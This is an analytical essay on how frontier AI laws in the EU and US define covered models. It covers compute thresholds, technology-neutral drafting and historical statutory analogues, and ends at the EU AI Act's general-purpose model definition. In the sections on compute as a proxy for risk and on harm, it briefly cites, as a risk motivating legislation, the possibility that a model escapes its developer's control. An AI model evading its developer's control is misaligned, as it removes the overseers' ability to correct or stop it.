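# Technology-neutral and architecture-specific definitions in frontier AI law

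## What a frontier AI definition has to do

Frontier AI laws place duties on companies that develop the most advanced AI models of the day. A company may have to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and the newest US state law will also require it to hire an outside auditor. Each law has to define the AI it covers. Legislators have used "general-purpose AI model" in the European Union and "foundation model" and "frontier model" in the United States, for overlapping groups of models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), guidance for developers from UC Berkeley, uses one umbrella term for all of these. In a statute, the differences between the terms determine who has to comply.

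Most of the definitions borrow their terms from the way engineers build language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These definitions are architecture-specific, meaning that their coverage depends on how a developer built or trained the AI. A technology-neutral definition describes functions or effects without naming a particular technique. Under either kind, a developer's lawyers need to be able to determine, before a training run that will occupy thousands of chips for months, whether the law will apply to the resulting model.

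### How a definition switches duties on

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, follows the usual approach of building one definition on another. It defines a frontier model, then a frontier developer as a company that has trained or "initiated the training of" such a model, and then a large frontier developer by revenue and spending. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. A company that newly qualifies as one has 90 days, or until a year after enactment if that is later, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, while a company just below the threshold has no such deadline.

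Since starting a training run can be enough to bring a developer under the law, the developer has to apply the definition before there is a model to examine. Computation thresholds suit this well because developers plan in advance how much computation they will use. Tests of a model's capabilities are closer to what legislators worry about, but developers cannot run them until the model exists.

Outsiders also need a way to check the developer's answer about whether the law covers a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, so a regulator could estimate the size of a training run from the invoices. Test results are harder to verify because evaluators use different methods, and a small difference could decide whether the law applies.

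The remaining requirements concern accuracy. A definition is underinclusive if it misses AI that the rule was meant to cover, and overinclusive if it includes AI that the rule was not meant to cover. A vague definition has both faults. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a companion piece on drafting, vagueness leads some companies to comply with rules that do not bind them and others to break rules they did not know applied, and the public pays for the extra litigation and enforcement.

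### How developers make today's leading models

A developer building a frontier AI model starts with an architecture, the structure of a neural network. The network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer also collects data: text from the web, books and computer code, often with images and sound.

The network then goes through self-supervised pretraining, the first large training stage. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more likely. Because the correct answers are already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and the program can repeat this step across trillions of tokens. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world,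 but it is better at continuing a document than at helping a person.

Fine-tuning corrects some of that by training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats these later stages as needing far less computation than pretraining. That was broadly true of models up to about 2024, but developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, especially to train models that reason at length before they answer.

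A model's capability keeps growing after training ends. A developer can connect the model to a search engine, let it run code, or build it into software that carries out long tasks as an agent. Anyone running the model can also use more computation on each answer, for instance by asking the same question many times and keeping the best reply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many improvements available after pretraining are worth as much as a fivefold increase in training computation, and some are worth more than a twentyfold increase.

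Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in their 2021 report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined it as a model trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The word "generally" is loose, but that does little harm in a description of a research trend. Two years later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 carried both "generally" and self-supervision into a legal definition.

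### What FLOP measures

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for closer scrutiny at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

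For a standard language model, a developer can estimate pretraining compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the program calculates the correction. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. The same model would exceed both if it were trained on 34 trillion tokens.

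An auditor can also check the compute figure against the developer's hardware rental records. Suppose the developer rented 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and would need about 87 days to reach the figure. If the invoices show 200 days, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

Calculating a model's training compute is easier than deciding what to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says there is no agreed standard for what to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and later training stages, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The difference hardly mattered when the later stages used little compute, but with large reinforcement learning runs it can determine whether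 a model crosses a compute threshold.

### Compute stands for capability, and capability for risk

Legislatures worry that a frontier AI model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or might escape its developer's control. The law uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions made of nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose.

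There is good evidence that capability increases with compute. Researchers have found mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. They may well be right, but the jumps are still a concern for regulators, because with many dangerous tasks what matters is whether the attempt succeeds.

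This link weakens over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half years, or 3.3 doublings. The estimate comes from earlier generations of models and the rate may now be different, but any further gain in efficiency makes a fixed threshold less reliable. A legal threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just under it, perhaps by moving computation from training to use. The article responds that the most advanced developers cannot cut training compute much without losing performance. That argument is more persuasive for a company trying to build the most capable model than for one willing to be slightly behind.

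The link between capability and risk is weaker. MegaSyn, a narrow tool for designing drug molecules, generated tens of thousands of highly toxic candidates in under six hours after researchers set it to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it. Specialised scientific models like this can need far less compute than frontier language models. Risk also depends on safeguards and access. A strong model behind a well-guarded service may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and retrain, and that nobody can withdraw after release.

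To see how the errors arise, suppose a statute covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its drafters wanted to cover anything at least as capable as a model trained with that much compute in the year of enactment.

- Three years later, company A trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At one doubling every nine months, methods have become 16 times as efficient, so the model performs like one that would have needed 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the year of enactment. The statute misses it.
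- In the same month, company B spends 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on badly prepared data. Its model turns out weaker than others that anyone can download for free, and is no more dangerous. The statute covers it.

Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A threshold of 10^25 would cover company A's model, but also many less capable ones. Sexton cites counts by Epoch AI, a research group, of at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, compared with a handful thought to be above 10^26. A higher threshold would exclude company B's model but miss more models like A's. California's legislature faced the same problem with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. One draft also covered models expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024, which would include models like company A's. The final text dropped that provision and added a minimum training cost of $100 million,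 so that the law would not cover cheap models as the price of computation fell.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a first filter that triggers a closer look. A short review would then show that company B's model needs little attention, but company A's model would not be reviewed because it never reaches the threshold. Underinclusion is therefore the worse fault in a law built this way, and harder to notice, because a developer outside the definition doesn't have to report anything.

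### The main measures in December 2026

The United States has no federal frontier AI statute, and the states have acted first. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes how New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Illinois largely copied both laws, according to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine call the result a de facto national standard. If so, a gap in the shared approach to definitions probably affects all three states.

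The federal government may yet displace these laws. An order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not itself repeal any state statute. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Progress in the House has been slow. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor.

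| Measure | Status | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Adopted June 13, 2024 | Sexton; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force | Effective January 1, 2026 | Cooley |
| New York: RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; Cooley |
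| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed July 6, 2026; most provisions effective January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | WSGR Data Advisor; DWT |
| US Congress: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Ripon Advance |
| US: Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Signed October 30, 2023; revoked January 2025 | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
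| California: SB 1047 | Vetoed | Vetoed September 2024 | *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* |

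## Technology-neutral law: what it means and how it has fared

Lawmakers were choosing between naming a technology and describing what it does long before foundation models existed. The U.S. Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed", so Congress did not have to amend that provision when CDs and memory cards arrived. Legal scholars call such wording technology-neutral. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress instead wrote detailed definitions of the devices it meant to cover, and the portable MP3 players that reached American shops six years later fell outside those definitions. Scholars still disagree about how well technology-neutral wording works.

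### What people mean by "technology-neutral"

People who recommend technology neutrality often mean different things by it, as Reed pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). In telecommunications it means treating rival technologies equally. EU law has required this since 2002, when phone, cable and mobile companies were starting to compete for the same customers. The aim was to let customers, rather than officials, choose the winning network. *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* quotes the instruction to national authorities to aim for regulation that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology.

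"Technology-neutral" can describe a law that is equally easy to follow whatever technique is used, one that names no technique, or one whose wording will still make sense in thirty years, which EU officials call "future-proof". A provision can meet all three descriptions, but often it meets only some. A rule that every lender must explain its refusals names no technique, yet it is much harder to follow for a lender that uses a large neural network than for one that adds up points on a form. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 names plutonium and particular isotopes of uranium, and that wording has lasted seventy years because the list of materials that can sustain a chain reaction has barely changed. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures defined a signature in general terms, but it guaranteed full legal effect only to a kind modelled on public-key cryptography.

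Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality mainly as advice to legislatures to abstract from particular technologies far enough for the law to last, but not so far that people can no longer tell what it requires. The right level of abstraction depends on the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. Frontier AI is an awkward case by these criteria because the technology changes very quickly, which favours abstract wording, but developers need legal certainty before they pay for a training run, which favours concrete wording. Koops suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules at several levels of legislation and evaluating them periodically.

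Almada argues in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* that all the meanings of technology neutrality involve delegation. Legislators who write neutrally leave somebody else to decide whether and how technical details matter. In *A Procedural Model of Technology-Neutral Regulation*, Almada holds that this is unavoidable, since somebody has to apply the general terms to actual machines. That may be a court, a regulator, a standards body or the company itself. If a statute covers "models that pose a serious risk", whoever assesses the risk effectively decides which models it covers, so it matters who that is and who can overrule them.

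In American politics, the phrase has also become an argument against AI laws altogether. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) takes neutrality to mean that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. No frontier AI law is neutral in this sense, however it defines a model. A legislature that has decided to regulate AI as such must still choose whether to single out one way of building it, and most of the scholarship on wording concerns that narrower choice.

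### The argument for neutral wording, and its weak points

The usual argument for technology-neutral law has three premises: techniques change faster than legislatures can amend statutes, the harm a law is meant to prevent does not depend on the technique that causes it, and a law that names a technique gives companies a reason to switch to another. If all three are true, a legislature should describe the harm or the function and leave out the technique.

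The least controversial argument for technology-neutral law is that technology changes faster than statutes do. The Mercatus Center's *Considering a 21st-Century Approach to Warrant Requirements for Electronic Information* prefers Utah's approach, which applies to all electronic information, to rules for individual technologies, which legislators would have to amend constantly. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which governs police access to stored messages, still protects emails less once they are more than 180 days old. In 1986 storage was expensive, and a message left on a server for half a year looked abandoned. Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) notes that the drafters meant the Act to accommodate new technology, but that parts of it are decades out of date. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase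 Statutory Coherence*, concludes that modern privacy law needs technology-neutral rules.

Paul Ohm, a law professor who works on surveillance, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). When a statute names a technology and people stop using it, legislators have to debate whether the police should have the same power over its replacement. Neutral wording extends that power without a debate. Something like this happened in 2001, when the Patriot Act rewrote the rules on pen registers, devices that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone. The new wording covered routing and addressing information for any electronic communication, so investigators could collect data about internet use under a weak standard that Congress had set for phone numbers.

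Ohm's argument depends on the legislature taking the second look. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to repeal the 180-day rule, but the Senate never voted on the bill. By then, a federal appeals court had dealt with much of the problem by holding that the Constitution requires a warrant for email. Police may have to go back to Congress for new powers when a surveillance law stops fitting the technology. But when an AI safety law stops fitting, developers are left without duties and have little reason to ask for new ones. A sunset clause would at least set a date for the legislature to revisit the law.

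Fast change has also led scholars to give up on lasting statutes in two different ways. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislatures should mostly avoid writing new statutes for new technology and let judges extend old principles case by case. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* holds that rules built to endure unchanged cannot work for AI, and proposes modular rules with several triggers that regulators keep adjusting. The first approach has a serious drawback if the worry is a catastrophe that has not happened yet, because judges usually need an injured party to bring a case.

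Brad Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), attacked neutral wording in copyright law on broader grounds. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply, summarises the attack as four problems:

- **Prediction.** Congress commits itself to regulating inventions whose costs and benefits it cannot foresee. It is like a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine.
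- **Penumbra.** Neutral laws have wide fuzzy edges, and because everyone assumes that they need no updating, people litigate at those edges for years.
- **Perspective.** Judges apply neutral words in non-neutral ways. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, and courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the software worked differently.
- **Pretense.** Extending old rules to new businesses tends to favour the incumbents.

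Greenberg's remedy was to replace the general rights with a right to exploit works through listed categories of technology. An expert agency would decide whether a new device was equivalent to one on the list. If it was not, its maker could usually go ahead by paying a licence fee. Linford agrees with most of Greenberg's analysis of the problem but rejects much of this remedy. A list of categories replaces one unclear boundary with many, because a court has to compare the new device with every entry. The disagreements about perspective move from the courts to Congress or the agency, and copyright owners have to wait for the agency to decide whether they have a right at all. The same objection would apply to a statute that listed kinds of AI.

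The premise about harm holds only for some harms. Fraud costs the victim the same whether it arrives by letter or by chatbot. But Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give the example of fake intimate images of real people. Image generators produce these instantly, cheaply and in bulk, so a rule requiring filters in the generators might prevent what a general ban on the images can't. With frontier AI, the risk of help with a biological weapon plausibly does depend on how the developer trained the model, because a model trained on scientific papers has learned things about pathogens that an agent trained only in a simulated warehouse has not. The risk that a system escapes its developer's control seems to depend much less on how it was trained.

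Burk's *Perverse Innovation* (2015) gave its name to a form of avoidance in which engineers put real ingenuity into products whose main merit is that they fall outside a rule's wording. Chrysler, for example, designed its PT Cruiser, a small family car, to count as a light truck under American fuel economy rules, which were looser for trucks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

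Burk does not think regulators can close every loophole, or that they should always want to. Patent law allows competitors to "invent around" a patent because doing so sometimes produces something useful. But under the doctrine of equivalents, swapping one component for a known substitute still infringes. Burk suggests a similar test for regulation, so that a trivial workaround would not avoid the rule. A frontier AI law could similarly cover any training method that does substantially the same job as the named one, though its scope would be less certain.

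Neutral rules can be evaded too. Limits on car exhaust are about as neutral as a rule can be, since they apply to what comes out of the tailpipe, yet Volkswagen evaded them for years with software that recognised the official test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Volkswagen was breaking the law, though, whereas a company that changes its technique to fall outside a definition usually isn't. Neutral rules can also be harder for honest companies to follow. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) observes that any company can understand an order to install a certain component, but that companies, especially small ones, may not know which technology would meet a required level of performance. Some regulators therefore list examples of technologies that qualify. Frontier AI developers can afford good lawyers, which reduces this uncertainty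 for them but doesn't remove it.

### Supercomputers and MTOPS

For decades the United States required licences for the export of powerful computers, because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s officials measured power as "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For a machine whose processors shared memory, the formula was:

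CTP = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + … + TPₙ)

Each TP is the rated speed of one processor, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. A machine with four 1,000-MTOPS processors counted as 1,000 + 0.75 × 3,000 = 3,250 MTOPS.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, Congress required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. The President could raise the limit, but at first only after a 180-day wait. Ordinary chips soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple began selling versions of a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded it. Presidents Clinton and Bush announced increases to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, 12,500 in February 2000, 28,000 that August, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. The limit rose 95-fold in a little over four years.

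Raising the threshold could not stop buyers from ordering many modest computers and linking them together. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported in December 2000 that this had made controls on individual machines ineffective. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, the type found in many traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 otherwise. Regulators thus made the rule more dependent on architecture, because they wanted to separate specialised machines from mass-market ones.

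This episode is the closest parallel here to the compute thresholds in AI law. But MTOPS measured the speed of a single machine, while training compute is a total that stays the same when a developer spreads a training run over many small machines. Splitting the work among several separate models could keep each model below the threshold, as splitting a supercomputer into a cluster once kept each machine below the MTOPS limit.

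### The Audio Home Recording Act and the Rio

In the late 1980s record companies feared digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of copies. The Audio Home Recording Act required makers of digital audio recording devices to build in a system that blocked second-generation copies and to pay a royalty of 2 percent of the price. In return, nobody could sue consumers for private, noncommercial copying with such devices.

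The Act defines a "digital audio recording device" as one designed or marketed primarily for making a "digital audio copied recording", which is a copy of a "digital musical recording". A digital musical recording is an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, and the term excludes any object that holds computer programs. CDs and tapes qualify. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia started selling the Rio, a pocket player that copied MP3 files from a computer's hard drive, and the Recording Industry Association of America sued to stop it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Diamond in 1999 because a hard drive holds programs as well as music and so is not a digital musical recording. The Act therefore did not cover the Rio, which could copy only from a hard drive.

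The Act did not cover the iPod and its competitors, which were sold without copy blocking or royalties. Another appeals court reached a similar result in 2020 for recorders that car companies had built into dashboards. The Act's architecture-specific definition left out the most important means of copying music for a decade or more.

It is less clear that the drafters made a mistake. When the record companies complained that the ruling would let any device escape the Act by passing music through a computer, the court replied that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". Congress had exempted computers on purpose, and music later moved onto them. The nested structure of the definition made the damage worse, because one exclusion in the innermost term removed whole classes of device from the law. American frontier AI bills also nest their definitions, usually with "foundation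 model" at the centre. A new kind of AI that falls outside the innermost term therefore falls outside every definition built on it.

### Genetically modified organisms in the EU

Directive 2001/18 defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". The definition is based on process, so two plants with the same DNA can have different legal status if breeders produced them differently. An annex exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones.

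Burk's main example of perverse innovation, which Wang and colleagues also use, is the response to Europe's strict and expensive regulation of crops made with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes directly. According to Burk, seed producers switched to radiation and chemicals, which alter the genome in many unpredictable places and face almost no regulation. Some of the resulting crops had to come off the market because they contained too much of a natural toxin.

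The example is weaker than it looks, because breeders had used radiation and chemicals for decades before the EU regulated genetic modification, and legislators exempted the practice for its long record of safe use. Companies that took it up were returning to an old method, so the incentive was real but produced little that was new.

Burk was also writing before the EU's Court of Justice ruled on gene editing, which is the more instructive part of the story. From about 2012, biologists could use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to make small, precise changes without adding any foreign gene. Seed companies hoped that this would fall under the directive's exemption for mutagenesis. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued that it should not, and in July 2018 the court agreed in Case C-528/16. The judges held that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are genetically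 modified under the directive's definition, and that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full authorisation, even though plants with thousands of random changes made by older methods were exempt.

The 2001 definition succeeded in covering a technique that had not yet been invented, but it provided no way to judge whether that technique deserved the same treatment. Many plant scientists thought it did not, while environmental groups thought the court's caution was right. The European Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025, more than seven years after the judgment. Under the deal, edited plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules. The reform moved the EU's focus from how a plant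 is made towards the plant itself, but it still used a numerical threshold. The Commission's proposal drew the line partly by counting changes to the DNA, with a limit of 20.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking, which Congress wrote in its present form in 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by "exceed[ing] authorized access". It does not specify a method of breaking in. It defines a computer by function, as a high-speed device for processing data, and excludes only a few devices, such as typewriters and pocket calculators. Prosecutors still use the law against kinds of attack that did not exist in 1986, and in that sense its wording has lasted well.

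At first the law mainly protected government and bank computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, and as the internet spread, that wording came within a few years to cover practically every device connected to it. Prosecutors and employers then argued that people exceed their authorised access when they use a computer for a purpose the owner has forbidden. In 2008 a jury convicted a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, of misdemeanours over a fake MySpace profile used to torment a teenager, on the theory that the profile broke the site's terms of service. The trial judge threw out the verdict the next year. Appeals courts disagreed for more than a decade about whether using a computer for a forbidden purpose broke the law.

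The Supreme Court settled most of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The justices held by six votes to three that this was not a crime under the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The majority wrote that the government's reading would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The Court left open whether only technical barriers put an area off limits, or whether a contract can too.

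It took 35 years to get that far, and in the meantime ordinary employees and researchers faced the uncertainty. Neutral wording was only partly to blame. Congress itself widened the set of protected computers, and "authorization" would have been vague even in a law that named every device. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that over- and underinclusion are faults of precise rules as opposed to open standards, and that a technology-specific law could be either a rule or a standard. They expect technology-specific laws to be precise rules more often, because legislators choose them for ease of administration. But a neutral definition of frontier AI could also include a precise number, such as a test score, and a technology-specific one could include a vague phrase, such as "broad data".

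### How far the episodes carry over to AI

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because lawyers write about statutes that misfired and hardly anyone studies definitions that worked. It therefore means little that three of the episodes involve specific wording and one neutral wording. The cases are better evidence of how definitions fail and how long repairs take. Presidents raised the MTOPS limit repeatedly, within months, because Congress had authorized them to. A political deal on the GMO rules took more than seven years, and Congress never repaired the Audio Home Recording Act. The speed of repair seems to have depended more on who had the power to make it than on how neutral the original wording was.

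The stakes were also different. When the Audio Home Recording Act failed to cover the iPod, musicians and record companies lost some royalties, and Congress could in principle have compensated them later. Frontier AI laws are partly about events that nobody could compensate for. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* similarly observes that telecommunications, where the EU's principle first developed, arguably posed smaller risks to society than AI does. If failing to cover a system that should be covered is much worse than requiring an unnecessary safety report, the copyright and telecoms experience probably understates the case for overly broad wording. Such wording can also harm people, as Van Buren's case shows, but a frontier AI law mostly binds large companies.

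### Why general-purpose models complicate the argument

All four statutes concerned technology with fairly definite uses, and most AI also had such uses until recently. Wang and colleagues argue that neutral rules worked for earlier AI because developers built each system for one task. A company that built software to screen job applicants knew it would be used in hiring. The company could learn what to avoid from a rule against discriminatory hiring that named no technique, and an auditor could check the software against known outcomes before anybody used it.

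A general-purpose model does not fit this arrangement. Its developer may not know whether customers will use it to screen applicants, draft contracts or write children's stories, and each use raises different concerns. A regulator who wants to impose duties on the model itself must rely on technical features, such as its size and the compute used to train it, because those are all that the uses have in common. Wang and colleagues say the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Evaluation is also harder because there is no single task to test, and results can change with the prompt or later fine-tuning.

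The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was technology-neutral. It classified AI by intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which would have left the developers of the most capable models with few duties of their own. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that approach looked inadequate, and legislators added rules for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy objected that this violated technology neutrality because the Act was supposed to regulate the application of AI, not the technology.

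Wang and colleagues nevertheless keep neutrality as the default. They want regulators to target uses and consequences, and to use technical proxies only under three conditions. First, neutral regulation must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. Second, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. Third, the benefits must outweigh the harms, such as burdens on harmless uses. They compare catastrophic risk from AI to nuclear safety, where regulators control materials and facilities in advance because punishing someone after a meltdown is useless. This reasoning gives the frontier AI laws a reasonable claim to meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second is more contested because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, there is little historical data on AI catastrophes.

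A law that meets all three conditions still has to choose its technical terms. Wang and colleagues describe a general-purpose system as one built using self-supervision and not trained for any specific task, and they call self-supervision perhaps its most distinctive feature. Yet nearly everything in their argument follows from the lack of a specific task. The developer of a general agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds would know just as little about its eventual uses, and evaluators would have just as much trouble testing it. They set aside transformers (the neural network design behind most language models) and billions of parameters because these reflect how engineers currently build such models, and the same may be true of self-supervision.

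## The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, however the developer trained it. The definition mentions self-supervision, but only as an example. But a company checking whether the Act's rules for these models apply to it will probably start with the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, whose test is much closer to a description of a language model.

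A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider under the Act. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

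### The wording of Article 3(63)

The definition starts with "an AI model", a term the Act does not define. The Act does define an AI system, and the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains the difference by quoting one of the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. According to the recital, a model is an essential component of a system and becomes a system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

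Article 3(63) mentions self-supervision and "a large amount of data" in a clause that starts with "including where", so neither is a condition. The definition covers a general and competent model that a developer trained by some other method, and it leaves out a self-supervised model that can do only one thing. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, breaks the definition into four elements and does not treat self-supervision as a separate one.

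The mention of self-supervision removes any doubt that the law covers the models everybody had in mind in 2023. A provider could object that legislators would not have included it if it made no difference, but this clarification gives it a purpose even if it does not narrow the definition. A court might still treat the example as a hint about the kind of thing the law covers, and hesitate to apply the law to something very different.

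Recital 97 makes that narrow reading hard to defend. It bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics", in particular its generality, and describes training "through various methods, such as self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning". Recitals do not create obligations, but EU judges use them to interpret the articles, as the Court of Justice did when it narrowed the exemption for mutagenesis in the 2018 gene-editing case.

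Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision at scale on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recital presents the number of parameters as one way among others to establish generality, so a smaller model, or one trained differently, can still qualify. The recital does make the definition easier to apply to self-supervised models, because their developers can count parameters instead of working out how general the model is. Recital 99 adds large generative models as a "typical example", because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

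The definition also requires that others could build the model into a variety of products. It does not matter whether the provider sells access over the internet or lets people download the model. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2 of the Act, in the consolidated text on Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, has similar exemptions, including one for models that serve only scientific research.

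These exclusions matter for frontier AI because a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research still seems to fall outside the Act, however capable it is.

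### How general, and how competent

The Act provides no measure for "significant generality" or "competently". The number of tasks a model performs depends on how finely they are divided. Translating a contract, summarising it and drafting a reply could be three distinct tasks, or one task called writing. An agent that has mastered 200 video games might perform 200 tasks or one. The Act also doesn't specify whether competence means matching an average person, a professional or other models. If the comparison is with other models, a model that counted as competent in 2023 may no longer do so.

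Koops's warning about overly abstract wording applies here. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), points out that "significant generality" remains undefined even after the guidelines, although the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for technical change. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list the required capabilities and tasks because models vary so much.

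The provider first decides whether its model meets the definition. The Commission, which alone enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, can disagree. If the dispute goes to court, the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision. Almada observes that neutral wording delegates the technical decisions to somebody else. That fits Article 3(63) well, and the Commission has made most of those decisions so far.

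### The Commission's test: 10^23 FLOP and the right kind of output

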